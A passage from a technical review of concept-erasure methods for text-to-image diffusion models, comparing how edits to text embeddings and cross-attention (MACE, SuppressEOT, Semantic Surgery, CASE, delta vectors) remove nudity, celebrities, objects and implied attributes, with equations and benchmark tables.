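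Blanking a few of the end markers may not be enough to remove the concept. *TRCE* (2025) tested this with the prompt "a photo of a woman without clothes" by cutting off attention to more and more end markers. The woman appeared clothed once all of them were cut off. Li and colleagues found that the end markers are nearly identical. When they replaced the prompt's words with one randomly chosen end marker, the picture still showed much the same content.

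But the later copies seem to be weaker. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), masking the words together with the first few end markers stopped the model from generating the subject, while masking positions 40 to 76 did not. *STEDiff* (2026) adds that the later end markers become less similar to the first one, and that this happens faster for complex prompts.

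The problem also depends on the model. Other generators may use a separate padding token in place of the end markers. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested 500 prompts, replacing the padding vectors with ones computed without the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and FLUX lost almost nothing, but the padding did carry meaning in two models whose developers had trained the text encoder for image generation. The tests did not cover Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, so they don't contradict the findings above.

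### How MACE cleans the surrounding words

*MACE* was an early attempt to remove these traces. Its first step changes the key and value weights of cross-attention. For the target "airplane", it compares a prompt that contains the word with a copy in which a neutral word, such as "sky", takes its place. Let $e_i$ be the vector of some other word in the first prompt and $g_i$ the vector of the same word in the copy. The difference between the two is what the airplane left behind. The method looks for new key weights $W'$ that turn $e_i$ into the key that $g_i$ used to have, while vectors $p_j$ from ordinary captions keep their old keys. In the row notation used above, it minimises

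$$\sum_i\big\|e_iW'-g_iW_K\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\big\|p_jW'-p_jW_K\big\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of keeping the old keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly, without any training:

$$W'=MW_K,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_i e_i^Te_i+\lambda\sum_j p_j^Tp_j\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i e_i^Tg_i+\lambda\sum_j p_j^Tp_j\Big).$$

The same calculation gives the new value weights. Since $M$ depends only on text vectors and $\lambda$, it is the same for the keys and values of every layer if $\lambda$ is the same throughout. By the equivalence explained earlier, multiplying every text embedding by $M$, including that of the empty prompt, would then have exactly the same effect as this step of MACE, even though the step edits the image network's weights.

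A small example shows the compromise in the formula. Suppose that text vectors have two axes, runway and airplane. After the word "airplane", the vector for "runway" is $(1, 0.5)$, and in the neutral copy it is $(1, 0)$. The vectors to preserve are a plain runway, $(1, 0)$, and a plain airplane, $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda=1$, the formula gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.22\\0&0.89\end{pmatrix}.$$

The contaminated runway becomes $(1, 0.22)$, so more than half of the trace is gone. But the plain runway, which needed no correction, becomes $(1, -0.22)$. A smaller $\lambda$ would remove more of the trace and distort the plain runway further.

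MACE leaves the keys of the target word itself unchanged in this step, to protect other concepts that use the same word. A second step trains a small additional change to the key and value weights for each concept, so that the image regions showing the concept stop attending to its name. In a test with 100 celebrities to remove and 100 to keep, a face classifier recognised these shares:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Removed celebrities | Kept celebrities |
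|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| first step only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| complete method | 4.31% | 84.56% |

With only the first step, about two thirds of the pictures still showed a recognisable celebrity, presumably because the names' own vectors still worked. Cleaning only the word's surroundings therefore fails, as does blanking only the word.

### Editing the whole sequence

The method of Li and colleagues, called SuppressEOT, changes the unwanted word and the end markers together. It puts their vectors into one matrix and splits the matrix into components with a singular value decomposition. The size $\sigma$ of each component then shrinks to

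$$\hat\sigma=e^{-\sigma}\sigma.$$

A component of size 5 shrinks to 0.03, while one of size 0.1 shrinks only to 0.09. The method thus suppresses whatever the word and the end markers have most strongly in common, on the assumption that this is the unwanted concept. The end markers also summarise the rest of the prompt, so the method can suppress some wanted content too.

On 100 everyday captions, this step lowered an object detector's score for the unwanted object only from 0.451 to 0.367. A second step lowered the score to 0.132. The second step adjusts the text embedding again during the first 20 denoising steps, using the U-Net's attention maps to weaken the unwanted object and protect the wanted ones. With both steps, each picture takes about half a minute in total.

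The weak result of SuppressEOT's first step could be due to the image network, or it could be because the step doesn't change the vectors for the other words in the prompt. In a caption such as "a car next to a house", the vector for "house" may contain traces of the car.

Tu and colleagues avoid this gap by changing every token. Their method first builds a broad description of the concept. For nudity, GPT-4 supplied related words and sentences, from which Tu and colleagues collected 4,769 token vectors. They found the $k$ main directions of this collection, the columns of a matrix $V_k$, and removed them from each token vector $c$ of a new prompt. In effect,

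$$c'=c-cV_kV_k^T.$$

This projection works like the one introduced earlier, but it removes several directions instead of one. On I2P, Tu and colleagues counted 743 body-part detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Removing one direction left 314 detections, three left 243 and five left 84. Removing nine left 62 but reduced the match between everyday captions and their pictures. A single concept vector would probably have missed much of the nudity-related content in the text.

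The projection also lowers image quality, so Tu and colleagues adjust the embedding again during part of the denoising to bring the U-Net's noise estimate closer to the original one. The original estimate contains the unwanted concept, and an unrestricted adjustment brings some of it back. They therefore remove the directions in $V_k$ from each adjustment as well:

| Version (five directions) | Detections on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
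|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified model | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| projection only | 78 | 16.89 | 30.51 |
| with unrestricted adjustment | 134 | 13.72 | 30.98 |
| with restricted adjustment | 84 | 13.66 | 30.80 |

SuppressEOT left 316 detections on the same prompts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SuppressEOT must be given the word to suppress, and many I2P prompts contain no obvious candidate, so Tu and colleagues had to pick the closest word automatically.

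*STEDiff* cites earlier work for a more basic objection, that the padding vectors are too entangled for anyone to manipulate one concept in isolation. Results from Tu and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic in practice. When they removed one of the 20 kinds of object in UnlearnCanvas, the removal succeeded in 90.90% of cases, and a classifier still recognised the remaining kinds in 99.02%. Perfect isolation may still be impossible, and the prompts in this test all follow a single template.

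Editing the whole sequence can handle traces of the concept in other tokens. The subtraction method of Xiong and colleagues also changes all 77 vectors. The same treatment should work on a prompt that includes an instruction to forget the concept, because its text vectors still contain the concept.

### Editing before the words mix

Another approach is to prevent the traces from forming. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) arrived at this approach in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* while studying harm to the concepts they wanted to keep. Their method adds a change $\Delta W$ to the key and value weights and requires $c\,\Delta W=0$ for every vector $c$ on a list of concepts to preserve. Since $c(W+\Delta W)=cW$, the edit should have no effect on those concepts.

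Zhang, Cheng and colleagues removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Recognition of the removed object fell from 85.9% to 0.8% on average, but recognition of the other nine also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. They attribute the drop in the other nine to the text encoder, which adds information about each word's position and then mixes information between words through self-attention. The vector for "church" in an actual prompt therefore differs slightly from the one on the list, and the guarantee covers only the listed vector.

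The FLUX version of the method instead edits the embedding layers of the text encoders. An embedding layer is a lookup table that gives each token its starting vector, before the encoder adds positions or mixes information between tokens. If the starting vector for "church" already represents something else, the other tokens can't pick up the concept of a church from it. Recognition of the removed objects fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, while recognition of other objects fell by only 0.6 points. FLUX differs from the earlier model in many ways, so the improvement may not be due to the new location alone. The edit also resembles replacing the word in the prompt, so a description of a church that avoids the word could get around it.

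### Telling a text failure from an image-network failure

An experimenter can separate the two kinds of failure by generating pictures from the same random seeds with both the edited embedding and the embedding of a prompt that never contained the unwanted word. Suppose the concept appears in 60% of pictures with the edited embedding and in 20% with the other. Both runs use the same image network, so the extra 40 percentage points must come from the embedding, either from traces of the word or from something the edit introduced. The concept would still appear in 20% of pictures even if the edit had removed the word perfectly.

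Li and colleagues' glasses example shows why this comparison is necessary. Over 1,000 pictures, the detector's score for glasses was 0.819 with the prompt "a man without glasses" but only 0.122 with "a face without glasses". Both prompts name glasses, so traces of that word alone can't explain the gap. The prompt "a man" often produces glasses too, which suggests that an association between men and glasses explains part of the failure to remove them.

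Some of the 20% in the illustration may come from the text embedding rather than the image network. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so its vector for "man" may already point slightly towards glasses. One test is to feed the same embedding to two image networks that use the same text encoder. If glasses appear more often with one network, the difference must come from the networks. Equal rates would be inconclusive, since both networks may have learned the same association from similar photographs.

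An experimenter can locate a trace of the concept in the text with the replacement technique of *Padding Tone*, which encodes a prompt made only of padding and uses the resulting vectors to replace selected parts of the real embedding. These vectors are less disruptive than zeros because the image network can receive them in normal use. Replacing the unwanted word, then the later words, then the end markers shows which of them the concept depends on. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, a single replacement before denoising is not enough, because joint attention keeps changing the text vectors. For FLUX, *Padding Tone* repeated the replacement before every attention block at every step and found that the padding picked up visual information during denoising that it had not contained at the start.

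## Named objects and people, paraphrases and scene associations

Semantic Surgery, a subtraction method by Xiong and colleagues, has some of the strongest published results for removing named objects and people through the text embedding alone. But its best object scores come from a version that also checks the finished picture, so the effect of that check must be separated out before the scores count as evidence about the text embedding.

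### Estimating how much of the concept is present

Semantic Surgery uses the subtraction introduced earlier, $E' = E - \rho\,\Delta$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $\Delta$ and rearranging gives the correct value of $\rho$:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle E,\Delta\rangle-\langle E',\Delta\rangle}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

This can't be computed directly, because $E'$ is the clean embedding that the method is meant to find. Xiong and colleagues therefore use the cosine-based estimate described earlier, which needs a threshold to separate prompts with the concept from prompts without it.

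To check that such a threshold exists, they generated 300 prompts for each of several concepts. For "chair", 100 prompts named a chair, 100 used a synonym such as "seat", and 100 replaced it with an unrelated object such as a lamp. The cosines for the named concept and its synonyms largely overlapped, and both were well above those for the unrelated prompts. The score therefore detects at least simple synonyms. The threshold varied with the task, from $-0.06$ to $-0.30$ in their experiments, so it has to be calibrated for each kind of concept.

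Removing several concepts at once creates another problem. The vectors for "gull" and "sparrow" both contain something of "bird", so subtracting one after the other removes too much of it. Semantic Surgery instead joins the names of all concepts that score at least 0.5 and encodes them as a single text. For these two birds, with $\phi$ for the text encoder and $\hat\rho$ for the estimated presence,

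$$\Delta_{\text{co}} = \phi(\text{“gull, sparrow”})-E_\varnothing,\qquad E' = E-\max(\hat\rho_{\text{gull}},\hat\rho_{\text{sparrow}})\,\Delta_{\text{co}}.$$

In one example, the prompt was "dog and cat playing together" and both animals were to be removed. Subtracting the joint vector produced a picture of children playing, while subtracting two separate vectors produced a muddled image.

### Ten kinds of object

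The object test used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs that includes airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats. Xiong and colleagues removed one class at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then generated pictures from plain prompts such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, and from paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". Paraphrased prompts for the other nine classes measured collateral damage. An object detector called OWL-ViT found the following shares, averaged over the ten classes:

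| Method | Removed object, plain prompt | Removed object, paraphrase | Other objects still generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.33% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% | 85.50% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% | 79.09% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% | 81.58% |
| Semantic Surgery, text only | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.38% |
| Semantic Surgery, with image check | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.56% |

UCE is the attention edit of Gandikota and colleagues, and Receler trains small extra modules in the cross-attention layers. All three attention-based methods did much worse on paraphrases than on plain prompts. MACE had the best score on plain prompts, but when prompts paraphrased the object, it appeared about seven times as often with MACE as with Semantic Surgery using the image check.

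The text-only row is the fairer comparison, since the other methods had no image check, though any of them could include one. On paraphrases, text-only removal still did best, with a rate less than half of MACE's. On plain prompts, it was the weakest of the methods shown. It did no measurable harm to the other objects, probably because the method leaves a prompt unchanged when the score is below 0.5.

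The text-only version also resisted nearly all of 380 attack prompts, which Xiong and colleagues describe as targeting object removal. The attack succeeded on four of them (1.05%), compared with 3.95% for MACE.

### One hundred celebrities

For celebrities, Xiong and colleagues repeated the MACE test described earlier, with 100 people to remove and 100 to keep. They used the text-only version and saw little sign that removed faces came back through the image network. A face classifier recognised about 0.5% of the removed celebrities and 93.6% of the others, compared with 4.31% and 84.56% for MACE. Image quality barely changed, with an FID of 14.45 against 14.06 for the unmodified model.

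The method's design helps explain why removing 100 names did so little damage. If a prompt mentions one celebrity, ideally only that name scores above the threshold, so the other 99 don't affect the embedding. A weight edit, by contrast, has to fit all 100 changes into the same matrices. UCE did badly on this test, and its image quality collapsed when removing ten or more people.

Celebrities are also relatively easy to remove through the text embedding, because a full name clearly identifies them in the text and few ordinary scenes are associated with one particular face. A prompt that identifies someone only by a film role or a famous photograph would be a harder test.

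### When the scene brings the object back

Xiong and colleagues admit one weakness, latent concept persistence, in which a removed concept returns through the image network's learned associations. Their only example with an ordinary object is the trees beside the road.

Their repair, the visual feedback loop, works as follows:

1. The model generates a picture from the text-only version of the edited embedding.
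2. A detector inspects the picture for every concept on the removal list and reports a confidence $v_i$ for each.
3. If it finds one, the method adds that concept to those already found in the text and computes a new joint vector $\Delta^*$.
4. The method subtracts the new vector from the original embedding, and the model generates a second picture.

The new embedding is

$$E''=E-\rho^*\Delta^*,\qquad \rho^*=\max_i\,\max(\hat\rho_i,\ \lambda v_i),$$

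where the maximum runs over the concepts in the new joint vector and $\lambda$ scales the detector's confidence. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 1. A text-only picture took 3.21 seconds, compared with 3.11 for the unmodified model, and a picture that needed the second pass took 6.43 seconds.

The loop makes the biggest difference when the text score has missed the concept, as it did with "a road". For "a photo of a cat", the first pass should already subtract at nearly full strength. Neither score can exceed 1, so the second pass has little room to subtract more.

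On the CIFAR-10 test, the loop lowered detections from 4.0% to 1.5% for plain prompts and from 6.4% to 2.0% for paraphrases. Xiong and colleagues present the loop as a remedy for persistence, but another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. With the loop off, they varied the text score at which the subtraction starts:

| Score needed | Removed object, plain prompt | Removed object, paraphrase | Other objects still generated |
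|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 24.2% | 88.40% |
| 0.5 (default) | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.38% |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 84.90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 almost halved the failures on paraphrases, without any image check. In the cases this fixed, the text contained evidence of the object, but the default threshold was too high to catch it. These were failures on the text side, and a better text score would fix them.

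The 4.0% for plain prompts is harder to explain, since it hardly changes with the threshold. Either a few prompts scored below even 0.05, which the loop could repair, or the object came back despite a subtraction at almost full strength, in which case the loop would barely change the embedding. If the second pass starts from fresh noise, some objects may also have disappeared by chance.

A more basic problem with using the object scores to judge persistence is that the prompts for the removed class all describe the object itself. A test of persistence would need prompts for scenes that only suggest the object, such as a runway for airplanes or a harbour for ships, and would compare the unmodified model with both versions of the method. The 2.0% is therefore a good result for paraphrases, but it doesn't estimate how often a scene brings an object back.

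The loop also depends on the accuracy of its detector. Xiong and colleagues used a different detector for the final scores, which avoids tuning the method to the detector that scores it. The loop's detector sometimes misclassified a truck as an automobile and triggered an unnecessary subtraction. With automobiles as the target, the model generated the other nine classes in 79.78% of cases, down from 87.56% before the removal.

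Xiong and colleagues also offer several mathematical guarantees, two of which bear on persistence. One says that the removed concept will rarely appear, but its proof assumes that a prompt embedding without the concept has zero chance of producing it. The first road picture is a counterexample, so this proof assumes persistence away. The other guarantee concerns the loop. If $R(E)$ is the probability that an unwanted concept appears, then

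$$R(E-\rho\Delta)\le R(E)-\rho\,\eta\,\|\nabla R(E)\|\,\|\Delta\|+\tfrac{L}{2}\rho^2\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Here $\eta$ measures how closely $\Delta$ aligns with the direction in which the risk rises, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $R$ can change. The bound guarantees an improvement when $\eta$ is positive and the subtraction is small enough. It is an assumption that the vector for "tree" points in that direction for a road prompt, and one successful picture is weak evidence for it.

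### Do text-based targets miss paraphrases?

The good scores on paraphrases seem to conflict with *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), which introduced the PURE method. Its abstract claims that paraphrases "consistently bypass" edits whose target comes from the text encoder's output for a few short prompts. PURE takes its target from cross-attention activations instead, on the grounds that these describe what the model is about to draw. Moon, Jun and colleagues have since revised the paper as *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (2026) and renamed the method CASE. The new abstract says only that fixed text embeddings "may not fully capture" how a concept is expressed.

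CASE starts from six short prompts for the unwanted concept, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". For each prompt it runs ten short generations from different random noise and records the output of every cross-attention layer, averaged over the image positions. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions of these outputs in each layer. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the directions of the unwanted concept and $P_R$ the projection onto those of concepts to keep. In the row notation used above, the edit to the key and value weights is

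$$W'=W\big(I-(I-P_R)P_F\big).$$

Anything within the set of directions to keep stays unchanged, but removal is weaker where that set overlaps with the set to remove. For example, if each set has a single direction and the cosine between them is 0.6, then 36% of the unwanted direction remains.

An edit at this point could in principle remove some scene associations. In the earlier worked example, projecting "tree" out of the text did nothing, but projecting it out after the value weights would change their output from $(1,0.6)$ to $(1,0)$. It would not remove the foliage that spreads from neighbouring patches through image self-attention. Moon and colleagues tested prompts that express the unwanted concept, so they did not measure this possible advantage.

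The paper's main evidence on paraphrases is a classification experiment. It used two sets of directions built from the same six prompts, one from text embeddings and the other from activations. A simple classifier was trained on each set to recognise the concept. On more varied prompts, the activation classifier found about five times as many of the prompts that expressed the concept as the text-embedding classifier did. This result measures only recall, not how often either classifier would raise a false alarm.

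The larger comparison uses the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), with 10,000 differently worded prompts for each removed concept. Moon and colleagues removed three cartoon characters and three celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. The columns for concepts to keep give the detection rate for nine others of the same kind:

| Method | Removed characters | Kept characters | Removed celebrities | Kept celebrities |
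|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.5% | 66.3% | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| CURE | 46.3% | 58.3% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| UCE | 1.1% | 48.2% | 0.2% | 47.4% |
| SAFREE | 11.1% | 44.0% | 5.1% | 31.4% |
| AdaVD | 3.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 60.6% |
| CASE | 7.7% | 59.8% | 10.2% | 60.7% |

CURE is the method most similar to CASE, but it builds its projection from text embeddings. It left almost half of the removed characters and celebrities recognisable, which supports the argument for using activations. The results for UCE and SAFREE fit that argument less well. UCE also takes its target from the text, and it suppressed both groups better than CASE but did more damage to the concepts meant to stay. SAFREE, which projects a concept out of the prompt's embedding, did worse than CASE on characters and better on celebrities, and it did much more damage to the concepts meant to stay.

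AdaVD removes the target from the value vectors of each new prompt. On these ordinary prompts, it removed targets better than CASE and preserved everything else at least as well. But it was more vulnerable to Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts, which brought back the removed celebrities in 41.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% for CASE. Moon and colleagues give CASE the best overall score because it balances ordinary prompts, attacks, retention and image quality. Its retention scores are somewhat inflated because the nine concepts tested are the same ones CASE was set to protect.

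The short prompts may also cause part of the trouble with text-based targets. When Moon and colleagues replaced the six short prompts with natural ones in an experiment on Pikachu, removal improved with both text embeddings and activations. Adding more natural prompts further strengthened removal with text embeddings but harmed other characters, while the activation version needed only a few natural prompts.

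The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues also found that UCE, a fixed edit derived from text, failed far more often on paraphrases than on plain prompts. Semantic Surgery instead scores each new prompt as a whole and subtracts the concept from the full sequence, so it does not necessarily share a weakness of targets built in advance from six prompts.

The tests also differ in difficulty. "A sleek jetliner" names a kind of airplane, and CLIP was probably trained on many captions that use the two words in similar ways. Pikachu described only as a yellow electric mouse would be harder to detect with a text score. Moon and colleagues did not include Semantic Surgery in their comparison, so its results on jetliners don't refute their argument or show that it would succeed on their prompts. Running the text-only version on the HUB prompts would answer much of the question.

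### Members of a category

Some prompts name the unwanted concept more specifically than the removal list does. With "mammal" on the list, the prompt "a poodle running in the park" still produces a mammal, because the similarity score does not reliably connect "poodle" with "mammal". Dai measured this on SEE, a benchmark with 79 basic objects and 5,056 variations on them. The CLIP-based evasion score measures how often a removed concept reappears through a related word. It was 91.65 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 29.54 for Semantic Surgery without the feedback loop.

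Six methods that edit or fine-tune weights, including UCE and MACE, scored between 81 and 85, so they barely prevented evasion. Their scores come from earlier publications, while Dai did new runs of the text-side methods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Semantic Surgery did less well on SEE's more direct prompts for the removed object, scoring 25.30, far above its 4.0% on plain CIFAR-10 prompts.

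To correct the problem, Dai uses WordNet, a lexical database that records that a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. The method looks up the words of the prompt, marks those that fall under the unwanted category and subtracts their vectors. A further rule covers compound nouns such as "baseball bat", which might otherwise count as a mammal.

Plain subtraction often scrambles the colours and other attributes of the objects that should stay. The second part of the method protects these attributes by adjusting the text embedding three times during the first 60% of denoising, so that each adjective and its noun draw attention from the same image regions.

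Together, the two parts lowered the evasion score from 29.54 to 10.02. The resulting score ranged from 1.56 for animals to 25.45 for indoor objects, many of which have compound names. The score for attributes leaking onto preserved objects fell from 82.22 to 38.30, close to the unmodified model's 35.01. The WordNet step accounted for most of the reduction in evasion. On its own, it also made related objects less recognisable, but the attention adjustments reversed most of that loss.

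On UnlearnCanvas, successful removal of objects rose from 90.16% to 94.27%, but recognition of the other objects fell from 98.27% to 94.63%. Finding more words to remove also increases the chance of removing something useful.

A dictionary of categories doesn't help with scene associations. WordNet lists a poodle as a kind of mammal, but a road is not a kind of tree, so the method would not subtract "tree" from "a road". A list of things that often appear together might trigger that subtraction, but it would also trigger it for many prompts whose pictures would never have contained a tree.

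### Removing an object during generation

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, avoid having to predict from the text what will appear. They argue that no collection of prompts can cover all the pictures that might contain a concept, so their method checks the picture while the model is still generating it. An intermediate latent is too noisy to inspect directly, but the noise estimate allows a prediction of the final result:

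$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-s_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{s_t}},$$

where $s_t$ is a number from the noise schedule that rises towards 1 as the picture becomes clean. The autoencoder turns the prediction into an image, and a detector examines it at two points. The early check can find large structures such as a bird, and the later one catches details such as a painting style.

If the detector finds the concept, the method changes the cross-attention for the remaining steps. With $p$ for the user's prompt and $p_n$ for a replacement that someone has chosen in advance, the new output is

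$$(1-M)\cdot\text{Attention}(x_t,p)+M\cdot\text{Attention}'(x_t,p_n).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the picture should change and 0 elsewhere. After the early check, the method finds these places by comparing the image queries with the key of the unwanted concept's name. Meng and colleagues observed that this works even when the name is absent from the prompt. After the later check, the mask covers the whole image. The modified attention also flattens the attention weights, because otherwise the start marker can receive so much attention that the replacement text has little effect.

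Xiong and colleagues' feedback loop discards the first picture and starts again with a different embedding, whereas Concept Corrector continues with the same picture and overwrites part of it. Meng and colleagues say that editing the prompt midway through generation or steering away from the concept can't remove features that have already formed. This agrees with Basu and colleagues' restoration experiment, in which the U-Net finished drawing objects after noise had replaced the text.

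Meng and colleagues tested six concepts, including objects, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and report that most appeared in no more than 5% of pictures. The prompts came from I2P, GPT-4o and attacks. The 5% figure isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 results, which come from a different model and different prompts.

In an image of a road with unwanted trees, the approach can find the trees even when there is no trace of them in the text. But it leaves image self-attention unchanged, so foliage outside the mask could still spread to neighbouring patches. It also depends on the detector being correct, so a truck misclassified as an automobile would lose some of its features halfway through generation.

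## Attributes that a word implies

A name in a prompt can add an attribute to the picture, much as the word "road" can add trees. Stable Diffusion draws Charlie Chaplin with a moustache even when the prompt is just "A photo of Charlie Chaplin". Such an attribute is hard to remove because the user wants to keep the word that produces it. *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (Koh, Hong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by correcting the name's vectors.

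### Charlie Chaplin's moustache

Koh and colleagues found that the image patches around the moustache have high attention weights on the tokens "Charlie Chaplin". These patches receive the name's value vector, which encodes the moustache along with the rest of Chaplin's appearance.

When a person's name alone makes the generator draw a moustache, adding "without a moustache" to the prompt and then weakening the word "moustache", as SuppressEOT does, is unlikely to remove it. Even deleting the word would leave a prompt much like the original. The added phrase also cannot change the name's vectors, because it comes after the name and CLIP's text encoder computes each word's vectors only from that word and the ones before it.

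Koh and colleagues therefore change the name itself. They encode the word "moustache" alone and take the vector at its position, which they call the delta vector, $\delta$. If the unwanted content takes several tokens, they average them. They then add a multiple of $\delta$ to the vector $e_w$ of each token in the name:

$$e_w^*=e_w+\alpha\,\delta.$$

A negative $\alpha$ weakens the moustache and a positive one strengthens it. Unlike the subtraction in Semantic Surgery, this edit changes only the name's tokens and doesn't require detecting the moustache in the prompt first.

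The effect on the values follows from the linearity of the projection:

$$(e_w+\alpha_v\delta)W_V=e_wW_V+\alpha_v\,\delta W_V.$$

The first term is what the name contributed before. The second is what the word "moustache" would contribute, scaled by $\alpha_v$. Suppose image features have two axes, face and moustache, and the name produces $(1, 0.9)$ while "moustache" produces $(0.1, 1)$. With $\alpha_v=-0.9$, the result is $(0.91, 0)$, which removes the moustache and slightly weakens the face. The subtraction works whether the name's moustache value of 0.9 came from its embedding or from the value weights.

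The keys are linear too. For an image position with query $q$, the attention score of the changed token is

$$\frac{q\,\big((e_w+\alpha_k\delta)W_K\big)^T}{\sqrt d}=\frac{q\,(e_wW_K)^T}{\sqrt d}+\alpha_k\,\frac{q\,(\delta W_K)^T}{\sqrt d}.$$

The last fraction is the position's score for "moustache", which is high on the upper lip. Plain subtraction uses a negative $\alpha$ for both keys and values, so the corrected name loses attention on the upper lip, where the correction is needed. Other tokens gain influence there, including the end markers, which still summarise a prompt about Chaplin.

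### Opposite signs for keys and values

The selective version of the method avoids this problem by inserting a copy of the name next to the original. The copy's key uses a positive $\alpha_k$, so it attracts attention where a moustache would form. Its value uses a negative $\alpha_v$, so those positions receive a value for "Chaplin" with the moustache subtracted.

The softmax determines how the two tokens divide their attention. If $m$ is a position's score for "moustache", the copy's share of the weight that the pair receives is

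$$p=\frac{e^{\alpha_k m}}{1+e^{\alpha_k m}},$$

and, per unit of that weight, the pair contributes $e_wW_V+p\,\alpha_v\,\delta W_V$. With $\alpha_k m=3$ on the upper lip, $p$ is 0.95 and nearly the full subtraction applies. With $\alpha_k m=-3$ on the hat, $p$ is 0.05. Where the score is zero, however, the copy still takes half the weight, so the subtraction can reach parts of the picture that have nothing to do with moustaches. Koh and colleagues limit such side effects by comparing the attention output with and without the change and keeping only the large differences. They apply a similar mask to the latent.

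No single altered text embedding could do all this, because the keys and values now come from different vectors. The method leaves the weights unchanged but works inside cross-attention, so it is best seen as a hybrid of text-embedding removal and an attention edit.

For the test, Koh and colleagues collected ten prompts that produce a particular unrequested object or feature almost regardless of the random seed, such as a pillow for "A photo of a bed". They generated 100 images per prompt and asked 50 people which method's results they preferred:

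| Method | Detector score for unwanted content | CLIP score for unwanted content | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.314 | 17.60 | – |
| Negative prompt | 0.265 | 16.46 | 4.54% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.392 | 18.34 | 2.15% |
| SuppressEOT | 0.389 | 18.41 | 1.36% |
| SEGA | 0.298 | 17.16 | 3.52% |
| Inst-Inpaint | 0.220 | 17.14 | 1.93% |
| Delta vector, selective | 0.113 | 15.92 | 86.47% |

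Prompt-to-Prompt and SuppressEOT made the unwanted content more visible than using no method did. Both need the unwanted word in the prompt, usually after "without", and naming it probably caused some of the increase. The table has no row for an unmodified model with the same "without" prompts, so the two methods may have improved on a worse starting point. Inst-Inpaint, which erases something from a picture by following a text instruction, had the second-lowest detector score, but in one example it erased a whole camera when the target was the lens.

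The delta vector reduced the detector score by almost two thirds, so the suppression was partial, although it looks complete in the example pictures. The test also used only ten prompts, which Koh and colleagues chose because the association was strong.

An ablation tested the two halves of the method separately, using a different detector. Changing only the keys gave a score of 0.049, changing only the values gave 0.037, and changing both gave 0.012. When only the values change, the copy and the original name share attention equally everywhere, so only half the subtraction takes effect. A larger $\alpha_v$ might have closed some of the gap.

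### A dog that wears glasses

Personalised models pose a harder problem. DreamBooth fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of one subject and ties the subject to an otherwise unused identifier, written $S^*$. If the photographs show a dog wearing glasses, the model learns the glasses as part of the dog. The prompt "A photo of $S^*$ dog" then produces a dog with glasses. Fine-tuning on so few pictures also degrades what the model learned before, including its general concept of glasses.

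In Koh and colleagues' example, the ready-made delta vector for "glasses" still removed the glasses, but the result looked less like the original dog. The vector no longer matched the particular glasses the model had learned, so Koh and colleagues computed a new one from a photograph of the dog and a mask $M$ that marks the glasses.

They first run the denoising process backwards on the photograph, which gives a reference latent $z^{\text{inv}}_{t-1}$ for every step. Then they adjust $\delta$ until adding it to both keys and values makes the model reproduce the glasses. With $\hat z_{t-1}$ for the model's own latent, they minimise

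$$\mathcal L_{\text{latent}}=\frac{\sum_t\sum_{h,w}M_{h,w}\,\big|z^{\text{inv}}_{t-1}-\hat z_{t-1}\big|_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w}M_{h,w}},$$

where $h$ and $w$ run over the positions of the latent. A second loss term makes the new token's attention match the mask. Once $\delta$ captures the glasses, switching the sign in the values removes them. In a user study, 73.2% of participants preferred the optimised vector to the ready-made one, judging both the removal and the dog's identity.

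Fine-tuning an image generator on photographs that link a new identifier to glasses comes close to a controlled test of a concept stored in the weights. The identifier had no meaning in the original model, and the experimenter knows which photographs introduced the link. If fine-tuning changed only the image network, the prompt has the same text embedding before and after, so any increase in glasses must come from the new weights. A correction to the text embedding can still remove the glasses, provided it fits the association in those weights.

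Some versions of DreamBooth also retrain the text encoder, so the embedding could contain the glasses. Custom Diffusion, another personalisation technique in the study, retrains only the key and value weights of cross-attention, but it also learns a vector for the identifier, which could also contain the glasses. A clean experiment would freeze the whole text side and count glasses over many seeds, before and after fine-tuning, with and without the correction. The published comparison for the dog consists of example pictures and the preference vote, so it doesn't show how often the glasses return.

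Not every personalised subject needs an optimised vector, either. Ready-made vectors removed the berries from a particular bowl, the cape from a figure and the yellow from a toy duck. For the bowl, the CLIP score for "berry" fell from 24.32 to 14.14, and 90.15% of participants preferred the result to those of the other methods. The trouble with the dog may have arisen because the word matched those particular glasses poorly, or because fine-tuning damaged the word's meaning. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

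### The default gender of a profession

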